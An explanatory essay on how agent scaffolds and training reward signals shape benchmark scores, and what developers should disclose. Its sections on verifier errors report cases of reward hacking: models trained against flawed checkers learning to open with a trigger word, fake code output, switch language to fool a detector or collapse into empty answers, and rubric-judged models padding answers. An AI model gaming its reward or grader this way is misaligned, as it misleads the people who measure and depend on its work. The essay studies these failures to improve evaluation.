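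A scaffold can use fewer tokens and still cost more. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' experiment, switching Kimi K2.6 from the minimal to the improved scaffold reduced its usage from 60.4 to 43.7 million tokens but raised the cost from $24.29 to $30.45, possibly because summarising old steps changes the text and leaves less of it to reuse from the cache. A disclosure should therefore list new input, cached input and output tokens separately, with the price of each.

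Testers should also state which part of a run the cost covers. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which presents a research agent, counts spending on MLE-bench only up to the first result good enough for a medal and excludes the cost of accelerator hardware. The figure is useful for someone who would stop at that point, but it understates the cost of a full run.

Failure counts are often missing too. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular software repositories for training and testing models. None showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the score. In 31 of 51 entries (one repository was split into two), the software dropped failures without a visible count.

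The definition of success can matter just as much. When Masters and colleagues kept the outputs fixed and changed only the definition, the pass rate on MLE-bench fell from 34.2% to 13.3%. They want developers to publish the full record of each run so others can regrade it under a different definition.

A score posted on Kimi K3's download page on Hugging Face is clearer than most. *Add LHTB (Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench) eval result* reports a score of 37.8 and explains that this is the average partial credit over 46 tasks, of which the agent solved only six, or 13%. A reader who saw only "37.8" might easily assume that the agent had solved more than a third of the tasks.

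### The same result disclosed in two ways

Suppose Heron Labs reports its coding result in one line, as a release might: "Heron-30B: 62.0%, pass@1, temperature 1.0, in-house agent scaffold." A full disclosure combining the two proposals could look like this:

| Item | Full disclosure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version 2.1; all 500 bugs; grader version 1.3 | Did the rival take the same test? |
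| Model and settings | Revision and precision of the published weights; vLLM version; temperature 1.0; one attempt; run on 3 November 2026 | Can an outsider run the same model? |
| Scaffold | HeronCode 1.4.2, with public code and system prompt; also used in reinforcement learning | Did the model practise with this scaffold? |
| Environment | Container digest; no network access | Could the agent look up the repair? |
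| Tools and context | Command line and file editor; 128,000 tokens; summaries of older steps | What could the model see and do? |
| Limits | 100 steps and 60 minutes per bug; two retries after a tool error | Would another budget suit the model better? |
| Checks and permissions | Agent reruns the visible tests; no access to hidden tests or files outside the project | Did the scaffold reveal the answer? |
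| Cost | 150 million new input tokens, 950 million cached and 9 million output, at $0.30, $0.03 and $1.20 per million | What would this cost to run? |
| Outcomes | 310 repaired; 121 wrong repairs; 38 out of steps; 9 out of time; 10 malformed requests; 12 container crashes | Why did the other 190 attempts fail? |
| Records | Logs of all 500 attempts | Can an outsider regrade them? |
| Second scaffold | mini-swe-agent: 290 repaired, or 58.0% | Does the model need HeronCode? |

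The one-line version answers none of these questions fully. With the complete card, a reader can also do some useful arithmetic. If all 38 attempts that ran out of steps had succeeded with a higher limit, the score would have been 348 ÷ 500, or 69.6%. Leaving out the 12 crashes would give 310 ÷ 488, or 63.5%. The cost of the whole test is:

150 × $0.30 + 950 × $0.03 + 9 × $1.20 = $84.30

The test cost about 27 cents per repaired bug. On a host that charged full price for cached tokens, it would have cost $340.80 in total, about four times as much.

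### Disclose the scaffold, fix it or vary it?

Even two complete cards would not prove which model is better. They can suggest why the scores differ, but only another test can separate the possible causes. If one scaffold retries failed commands and the other doesn't, a reader can see that difference but not how many points it accounts for. Zhang, Xu and colleagues expect too much of disclosure when they suggest that a reader could compare two cards and tell whether a gap comes from the model, the scaffold or their interaction.

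Giving every model the same scaffold removes this difference, but it used to be rare. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had tested four or more of their models with the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks. They ran 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

Testing several scaffolds shows how much the ranking depends on the scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ask testers who do this to report how far scores spread across models and across scaffolds, how often the ranking reverses, and how strongly model and scaffold interact. Their own test of nine model-scaffold combinations cost about $216 in model fees. MLE-bench is much more expensive to repeat, since one pass can take 1,800 hours of processor time on top of the model fees.

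Gorinova and colleagues, who work for a company that sells software for coding agents, propose a less demanding compromise. They want leaderboards to require entries to report the model, scaffold version, environment hash and dataset version, and to include at least one test that changes something other than the model.

For an open-weight release, the best compromise is probably to disclose everything and report two scores, one with the developer's scaffold and one with a public scaffold that rivals have also used. Moonshot AI reports both scores for Kimi K3 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. The model scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own Kimi Code scaffold and, according to a note on the model card, 67.3 with the public scaffold mini-SWE-agent on the official leaderboard. This result therefore did not depend on Moonshot's scaffold, but the same may not be true of Kimi K3's other scores or of rival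 models.

### Objections to disclosure and common scaffolds

Developers may object that their scaffolds are trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues answer that a public record need not include source code or private prompts. A developer could publish a hash of the prompt (a code calculated from its text) and show the original to authorised auditors. Readers could use the hash to check whether two results used the same prompt, but not whether the prompt contained hints about the benchmark. Much of the information on Heron's card, including the time limits, network access, cost and failure counts, would reveal little about the scaffold's design.

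The secrecy argument is even weaker for open-weight models. People who download the weights do not get the secret scaffold, so they cannot run the agent that produced the score. The developer can keep that scaffold private and also publish a result obtained with a public scaffold.

A common scaffold can also favour some models over others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a scaffold that was tuned for one model and produced a lower score with another. Even a very simple scaffold isn't necessarily neutral, because some models may rely more than others on help with context or errors. Using two common scaffolds with different designs would be fairer than using one, but more expensive.

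A developer may also train a model with the scaffold it later uses for testing. Gorinova and colleagues point out that a model may have learned particular conventions for using tools, so some scaffolds may suit it better than others. Customers who will use different software need to know whether the model was trained with the test scaffold, but neither the Harness Card nor the five-field schema covers this. Gertler and colleagues' record lists the model used with each scaffold, but has no separate field for whether the model was trained with it. Heron's card includes this information because it could explain a drop in performance with another scaffold.

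Much of a full disclosure can be automated, which partly answers the last objection, that it takes too much work. The scaffold already has its settings and can count tokens and steps. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote small additions for two public scaffolds, about 30 lines of code each, that save a disclosure file after every run. *Add SkillsBench v1.1 evaluation result*, on Hugging Face, likewise adds a single file to the page of the open-weight GLM-5.1. The file's source names the scaffold and confirms that all 261 attempts were included. Some parts still need human judgement. Software can count timeouts, but someone must read the logs, or have a model read them, to work out why a repair was wrong. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's checking program tests only the format of an entry, so it would accept a temperature of 999.

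A lack of incentives may be a bigger obstacle to disclosure than the work involved. Since 2024, Chan and colleagues have encouraged anyone reporting an MLE-bench score to state the scaffold, internet access, hardware and running time, but people can easily ignore this request. Leaderboards could refuse results without this information, as Gertler and colleagues suggest. Such a rule would not affect scores that developers publish only in their own model cards, so buyers would have to demand the same details there.

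## How does the reward signal change what a benchmark gain means?

A scaffold disclosure describes the test, but a score also depends on what the model learned in training. Suppose Heron Labs adds a round of reinforcement learning, and Heron-30B's coding score rises from 55% to 62%. If the reward came from thorough tests on varied programs, the model has probably become better at programming. If it came from a judge model that gives confident explanations higher scores, or from the same weak tests that the benchmark uses, the gain may not reflect better programming.

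### What the common rewards measure

Developers use several kinds of reward and often combine them:

| Reward | What earns it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | A final answer that a program recognises as equal to the reference answer | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Test execution | Code that passes a set of tests | Accepts wrong code that the tests don't catch |
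| Formal proof checking | A proof that a checking program such as Lean accepts | Accepts a valid proof of a badly translated problem |
| Judge model | Approval from a language model | Accepts wrong or even empty answers |
| Rubric | Weighted criteria that a judge model ticks off | Accepts partial matches and overlooks flaws that no criterion covers |
| Learned preference model | A high score from a model trained on people's choices between answers | Favours length, formatting and the annotators' biases |
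| Majority vote | Agreement with the model's own most common answer | Rewards a mistake that the model makes consistently |

Small details of the software matter a great deal in answer matching, even though it looks like the safest of these. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) rewrote correct mathematical answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and gave them to four widely used matchers. The matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two settings of the same software library gave different results for 49.9% of them. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the figures are not error rates for a real training run. One matcher also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a difference of 0.01%. It accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, although it rejected 101 when the answer was 100.

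*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects evidence on the other rewards from 58 studies of verifier errors. On MATH-500, one answer matcher rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. For code, an automated search found incorrect repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it sampled. Even Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the original problem.

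The typical errors have exceptions. In one study, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote rejected a repair known to be correct.

Rewards based on majority voting can be mostly accurate at first. In one training run, the model's most common answer was initially correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it, so they correctly earned no reward. But in another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 training steps while the average reward kept rising.

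### How a wrong reward changes the model

Many open models learn from these rewards through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same task. Each answer's reward becomes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the earlier example, three of Heron-30B's eight solutions passed the tests. Suppose only two of those three are correct, and the tests missed a bug in the third.

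mean = 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375

standard deviation = √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484

advantage of each accepted solution = (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ +1.29

advantage of each rejected solution = (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ −0.77

The buggy solution gets the same positive advantage as the two correct ones. With perfect tests, the correct solutions would have had an advantage of +1.73 and the buggy one −0.58. The mistake therefore trains the model toward the buggy solution instead of away from it, and weakens the training signal from the correct ones. If the tests had accepted all eight solutions, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

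Two rates describe a verifier's mistakes. The false positive rate (FP) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false negative rate (FN) is the share of correct answers it rejects. Researchers combine them in a single number:

J = 1 − FP − FN

Heron's tests accepted one of six wrong solutions and rejected no correct ones, so J is 1 − 1/6 − 0, or about 0.83. J is also the gap between the average reward for a correct answer and the average reward for a wrong one. On MATH-500, J is about 0.90 for the answer matcher and 0.50 for the judge model.

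If errors occur at random, theory predicts that a model learns more slowly as J shrinks, learns nothing when J is 0 and gets worse when J is negative.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

Experiments broadly support this prediction for random errors. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so J was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When they reversed half the rewards, J was 0 and the model did not learn.

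J is only a rough guide, however. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. The pattern of the errors matters too. On a coding task, reversing 15% of rewards a whole group at a time did little harm, but reversing 10% of rewards individually lowered the score by three to five points. Slower learning can also lower the final score if the developer stops training at a fixed date or budget.

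A model can learn to trigger a verifier's systematic errors, but not its random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added faults to a perfect verifier. Without the faults, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

In one version, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with "Certainly!" and still worked through most sums properly, but it stopped improving early because nearly every answer earned a reward. Its final accuracy was 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 85.6% for normal training. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model began to write Python-like code and invent the code's output, rather than just adding the word. For the sum above, it gave −33.0534 instead of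 79.637.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given the answers containing each trigger. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, so that correct answers have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If "Certainly" appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its average is:

(1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) ÷ 3 = +0.96

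If "python" appears only in wrong answers, its average is −0.58. In the experiments, rewarding a common phrase whose average was negative led to collapse, while rewarding one whose average was positive usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative average tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much harm it did. A verifier that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one caused a plateau. One that accepted near misses only above or only below the correct answer made fewer mistakes at the start but did more harm, probably because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

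False negatives were less harmful. A verifier that rejected every answer in English delayed learning, but both models improved at arithmetic after they began producing answers it accepted. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model repeated English words until the language detector misclassified its answers. An arithmetic score would not show either change.

These were artificial faults in a simple task, but models have exploited real judge models in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

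It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest open models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models above 32 billion parameters. Many current releases emphasise long agent tasks, but Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors in such tasks.

### An experiment with leaky tests

Some systematic errors do surprisingly little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined this using the flawed tests in MBPP, a real benchmark of short Python tasks. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypothesis and analysis before collecting the results.

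Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP tasks in two sets of five 400-step runs. One set rewarded the model for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same. Zhang then graded all the models on 292 tasks they had not trained on, using the larger type of test suite.

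The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On the new tasks, they scored only 0.20 points lower (90% confidence interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher). The extra reward therefore came almost entirely from easier grading, and it neither helped nor noticeably harmed the model's ability.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded but that failed the larger suite, and found that only 48% of them, more than 1,300, were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits.

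The model apparently did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. No single word or trick would pass every test. When a correct program and a wrong one both passed, they received the same advantage, so the reward did not favor the wrong one. Two other small models gave similar results.

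The experiment does not show that weak tests are harmless in general. Both sets of runs improved by only about two points on the new tasks, and Zhang's data could barely rule out a loss of 0.75 points, about a third of that gain. A larger model might also find exploits that these models missed. But the result is a good reason not to treat a rising training reward as evidence of a better model.

Developers can find many of the tasks with weak tests in advance. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and checked which ones passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. On the tasks this check flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the others.

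### When a rubric rewards the wrong qualities

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a single correct answer, such as medical advice. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. In one version of their method, the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria. An essential point counts 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall counts 0.9. If an answer covers one point of each kind but falls into the pitfall, its reward is:

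(1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) ÷ (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 0.69

An answer with a serious error can still earn more than two-thirds of the maximum score, or the full score if the rubric doesn't mention the error.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they used three leading models to check whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had newly credited.

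When the weak judge graded medical questions, all three models rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at first and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge's false positive rate before training was only 10.3%, which gave little indication of how high its share would be. It typically erred by crediting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

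Even the stronger judge did not guarantee better answers. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubric, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they chose the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.9 points lower for conciseness.

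The rubrics probably explain much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the total weight, while those that check accuracy or penalise unwanted content carried only 8.6%, so adding material was usually a good way to earn reward. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and they ran each setup only once. Another limitation is that other models judged which answers were "better", although those models agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

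### Scores that rose with random rewards

The examples so far involve rewards that are at least related to the task. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that some models improve even when the reward is pure chance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, with five different rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
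|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must have learned to make better use of something it already knew. Shao and colleagues noticed that before this training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in about 95% of its answers. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

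Random rewards helped much less elsewhere. Llama and OLMo models' scores usually stayed flat or fell. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on correct answers changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers did clearly better.

The size of the original gains is also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several such experiments compared the trained model with a starting score that was too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the debate, gives a corrected starting score of 64.3%. If the trained scores stayed the same, random rewards would have added 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and correct rewards 14.2 instead of 29.1. The choice of prompt can cause a difference this large. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the researchers describe an irrelevant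 prompt that raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the remaining gain. Shao and colleagues suggest clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can grow in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Training on random rewards might therefore strengthen behaviors that are already common, such as writing code. When the team removed clipping, the consistent improvement disappeared.

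Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models. They think a strong model can withstand random rewards because it produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gains to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds the hypothesis that meaningless rewards push the model to retrieve memorised answers.

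*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that none of these explanations is complete. The experiment used freshly generated arithmetic problems, which makes leaked answers an unlikely cause. Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since both saw the same accidentally rewarded mistakes, the difference must come from the models themselves. Mao and colleagues think the later checkpoint had abilities it was not yet using reliably.

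With random rewards, the later checkpoint once rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but this was the best of 16 runs that gained only 4.5 points on average. Picking the highest-scoring run requires knowing the correct answers, so it reintroduces the information that random rewards leave out.

No explanation is clearly established, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Whatever the explanation, an improvement on an old mathematics benchmark, especially by a Qwen model, is weak evidence that a new training method works unless the developer also reports results for random or format-only rewards.

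### Points from formatting, guessing and a shared grader

Training can also make correct answers easier for the grader to recognise. Suppose a model solves 300 of 500 problems, but the answer matcher rejects a fifth of its correct answers because of their format. The model scores 240 ÷ 500, or 48%. If training with the same matcher teaches it to use the accepted format every time, its score rises to 60%, though it still solves the same 300 problems. The consistent format is useful for software that needs it, but the model has not improved at mathematics.

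The score may also rise because the model guesses more often. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the model does better on average by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know. Suppose Heron-30B answers 300 of 500 factual questions, gets 180 right and declines the other 200. After training, it answers everything and guesses a fifth of those 200 correctly. Its score rises from 36% to 44%, but its wrong answers increase from 120 to 280. A hospital or law firm would probably prefer the old model. Readers could detect this change if the release reported how many questions the model declined before and after training.

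A higher pass@1 can also mean that the model has become more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey examined three models trained by majority vote. Their pass@1 stayed flat or rose, but they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%. Consistency is more valuable to someone who asks once than to someone who can check many attempts and keep the best.

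A benchmark gain may be most misleading when training and testing use the same grader, because the model may have learned that grader's mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to issue rewards and grade their HealthBench results. Their method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a simpler one that asked a judge for a single rating. On GPQA Diamond, where most answers need no judge, the advantage was 7%. The shared grader cannot explain the whole difference between these two advantages, since the simpler method also trained on a judge's ratings and the two benchmarks test different things. But Mahmoud and colleagues' results with the same judge are a good reason to want a second grader.

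The same questions apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement over Kimi K3, which followed much more reinforcement learning. If the rewards came from hidden tests on varied command-line work, a higher Terminal-Bench score is good evidence of a more capable agent. If the training tasks closely copied the benchmark's format and grader, the score is weaker evidence of ability on other work. Outsiders can run both models on new tasks with a different grader to see how much of the gain remains.

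## How should reward signals be reported?

Outsiders can retest an open-weight model with a different grader, but only the developer can report its training rewards, because they can't be read from the weights. Researchers have proposed what such a report should contain, first for learning systems in general and later for RLVR.

### An early proposal and its uptake

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed a document that states what a system optimises and why. They had introduced the idea in a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley. They argued that model cards don't record why the designers chose a particular learning algorithm, what they expected from it or what evidence would challenge those assumptions.

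A Reward Report has 26 entries on the system's basic details, goals, social effects, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Several would help someone reading a benchmark score. The designers list the measures that make up the reward, and separately any they used only for tuning. They describe known cases of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. They explain how they scaled and combined several reward terms into one number, and when their measurements are valid. A changelog records later changes and the reasons for them.

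The main example was BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta launched in August 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback. Gilbert and colleagues prepared the report in correspondence with the chatbot's designers and asked, among other things, which outputs would make Meta take it offline. They also wrote reports on a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. The format suits services that keep changing after launch, but it mostly requires explanations, so a developer could answer the entry on valid measurements with "our tests are thorough" without publishing an error rate.

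Developers do not seem to have adopted the format. The home page of Reward Reports links to a template and a contribution guide, but lists no reports by developers on their own products. The Reward Reports team organised a conference workshop to produce more examples. Lambert taught the format in Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* and invited readers to contribute, because companies were largely unregulated and "the burden of documentation falls on the public". But the public cannot document a reward that a company does not disclose. Two later proposals for RLVR, from Gupta and Joshi and from Tu and colleagues, do not cite Reward Reports.

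### A protocol based on known verifier errors

Gupta and Joshi end their survey of verifier errors with a reporting protocol. This table lists its main items with findings from the survey that support them:

| What to report | Supporting finding |
|---|---|
| The verifier's name, version and coverage, and how it extracts answers | Answer extraction alone shifted scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points |
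| Whether a judge grades single criteria or whole answers, and how much it may write | On hard, disputed criteria, the accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85% |
| The benchmark's grader, separately from the training verifier | The same training method scored differently in papers that used different graders |
| False positive and false negative rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training | As the model it graded got stronger, the share of wrong answers one verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% |
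| Whether errors are random or systematic, with separate tests for each direction | At the same J of 0.3, a code model scored 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives did |
| Attempts to fool judge models, and the share of invalid responses | Simple patterns fooled some verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases |
| A more trustworthy "oracle" reward beside the training reward | On logic problems, the two drifted apart from about step 250 |
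| Final and best checkpoints, pass@k as well as pass@1, and variation between runs | Training on a model's own wrong answers pushed pass@k below the original model's level for every k above 1 |
| Several model families, random and format-only rewards, new benchmarks and a contamination test | Random rewards raised a Qwen model's scores on an old benchmark |
| Results by problem and category | About two-thirds of one gain on audio tasks came from a single template |
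| For majority-vote rewards, the share of rewards that are correct | In one run, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose |
| An audit of the reference answers | In a sample of database-query problems, 62% had annotation errors |
| Distillation data filtered to remove reward hacking | After training on examples of which 1.2% contained hacking, two of six models began to hack within 100 steps |
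| The verifier's verdicts and code | A verifier's errors on eight answers to the same problem were correlated, which others can check only with the verdicts |

They also advise against treating entropy as a sign of healthy training. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

A developer with a perfect verifier would use it for training, but the oracle can be a check that is too expensive to run on every answer, such as an expert's review of a small sample.

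The evidence for measuring errors twice is suggestive but not conclusive. The verifier that got worse had no reference answers and was tested outside reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that verifiers with reference answers deteriorate in the same way. Error rates by difficulty would also be more useful than an average, which can mislead. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter.

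The protocol is mainly for papers that compare training methods, and some of it doesn't suit a model release. For example, a company releasing one model has little reason to repeat the training on several model families. The protocol also has no entry for how a developer combines different rewards. Gupta and Joshi write that studies rarely describe their verifiers well enough for others to reproduce the errors, but they do not count how many of their 58 studies would meet each item.

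### A minimum standard for claimed gains

Tu and colleagues want readers to treat RLVR gains as provisional unless the report meets a minimum standard. The report must compare the trained model with its starting point using the same number of attempts and the same settings, show how accuracy rises with the number of attempts, and give the variation across at least three random seeds.

The developer must also state how many questions each model left unanswered, its accuracy on the questions both models attempted, and its calibration error. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, the gap is 0.30. Confidence can come from the model's own words or from its token probabilities, so the developer should state which it used.

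If a judge model grades the outputs, the developer must have it grade the same outputs with several prompts and report the spread in scores. The standard also requires developers to screen each benchmark for contamination and to include at least one benchmark with no sign of a leak.

To find out how much such controls matter, Tu and colleagues retested published models with one grader, one family of prompts and matched budgets, averaging scores over 32 attempts per problem. The table gives AIME 2024 results for four small models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which scored 31.15 in the same test.

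| Model | Published score | Retest | Retest gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.70 | 30.94 | −0.21 |
| STILL-3 | 39.33 | 31.46 | +0.31 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.10 | 38.54 | +7.39 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning v1 | 48.13 | 45.62 | +14.47 |

The gains of Open-RS3 and STILL-3 disappeared, while DeepScaleR and the Nemotron model remained clearly better than the starting model. Averages over six mathematics benchmarks show the same pattern, with the starting model at 49.5, Open-RS3 at 49.0, STILL-3 at 50.7, DeepScaleR at 55.6 and the Nemotron model at 60.2.

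Typical answers from Open-RS3 and STILL-3 were about a fifth shorter than the starting model's, at roughly 9,000 tokens instead of 11,400. Accuracy does not measure this improvement, but users who pay by the token would value it, so developers should report answer length beside accuracy.

Tu and colleagues compared 14 published results with their own retests. Eight of the published scores were higher and six were lower, with a median difference of 1.3 points. The published results often used different measures and settings, so Tu and colleagues treat the differences as evidence of how sensitive scores are to the test setup. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Tu and colleagues' standard requires intervals, but their tables of retested models give averages without them.

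Reporting accuracy alone is not enough because it can hide how often a model leaves questions unanswered. In a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A third model, trained only to imitate worked examples of reasoning, left 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning is not the only possible cause of the drop.

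A model that leaves fewer questions unanswered can also be more accurate and better calibrated. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. Its accuracy on shared questions was higher (34.6% versus 27.5%), and its calibration error was lower (0.317 versus 0.496).

### An audit of 42 papers

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, measured how often researchers report some of this information. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which tokens, steps or tool calls deserve credit for a reward. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, and many newer methods try to divide the credit more precisely. Zhang audited the full text of 42 papers that introduced such methods.

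Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated the training, compared with nine of the 27 on agents, mixed tasks or several agents working together. Another seven papers repeated only the evaluation, and 21 reported no uncertainty. The new method and the one it was compared with used the same model, data and budget in 19 papers, and matched only partly in 21.

Researchers can only tell whether a method works reliably by repeating the training, because repeating the evaluation only shows how much a finished model's score varies. If every run had a 50% chance of collapsing, as in the experiment where a flawed judge led five of ten runs to collapse, a researcher who trained once would have a 50% chance of seeing no problem. With three runs, that chance would fall to 12.5%. Tu and colleagues used their three seeds to retest finished models, so their results could not show how much outcomes vary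 between training runs.

The audit is much less informative about rewards and verifiers. Zhang recorded whether each method used auxiliary supervision, such as a reward model, a process verifier or a judge model, but published no count of how often that information was missing. The published fields do not include the verifier's name, version or error rate. This gap matters because 32 of the 42 methods address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps. Zhang's checklist for future papers has no verifier entry either, although Zhang asks authors to use a separate card to declare the reward or verifier behind a claim about credit.

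The 42 papers are not a random sample, and Zhang warns against applying the counts to the whole field. The counts also come from research papers, which may differ from the reports that accompany model releases.

### A worked disclosure

Heron Labs could combine these proposals to describe the reinforcement learning that raised Heron-30B's coding score from 55% to 62%. In this table, "inferred" marks details that no proposal explicitly requests but that follow from the evidence on verifiers and contamination:

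| Item | Heron-30B's entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by domain | Code (50% of tasks): 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0. Mathematics (30%): 1 for a matching answer, otherwise 0. Factual questions (20%): 1 if correct, 0.3 for declining, 0 if wrong | Gilbert and colleagues; split by domain inferred |
| Verifier versions | HeronTest 2.3 for code; MathMatch 1.8, with no numerical tolerance | Gupta and Joshi |
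| Judge model | Name and exact revision of an open-weight model; public prompt; used for factual questions | Gupta and Joshi |
| Wrong answers accepted, start → end | Code 6% → 15%; mathematics 1% → 1%; judge 12% → 31% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Correct answers rejected, start → end | Code 2% → 2%; mathematics 9% → 2%; judge 8% → 6% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Audit behind the error rates | Experts checked 200 correct and 200 wrong answers per domain at each stage | Inferred |
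| Judge stress test | Factual accuracy of 41% to 47% under four grading prompts | Tu and colleagues |
| Problem sources | Contest archives to March 2026; GitHub issues to June 2026; 20,000 problems written by a larger, named model | Inferred |
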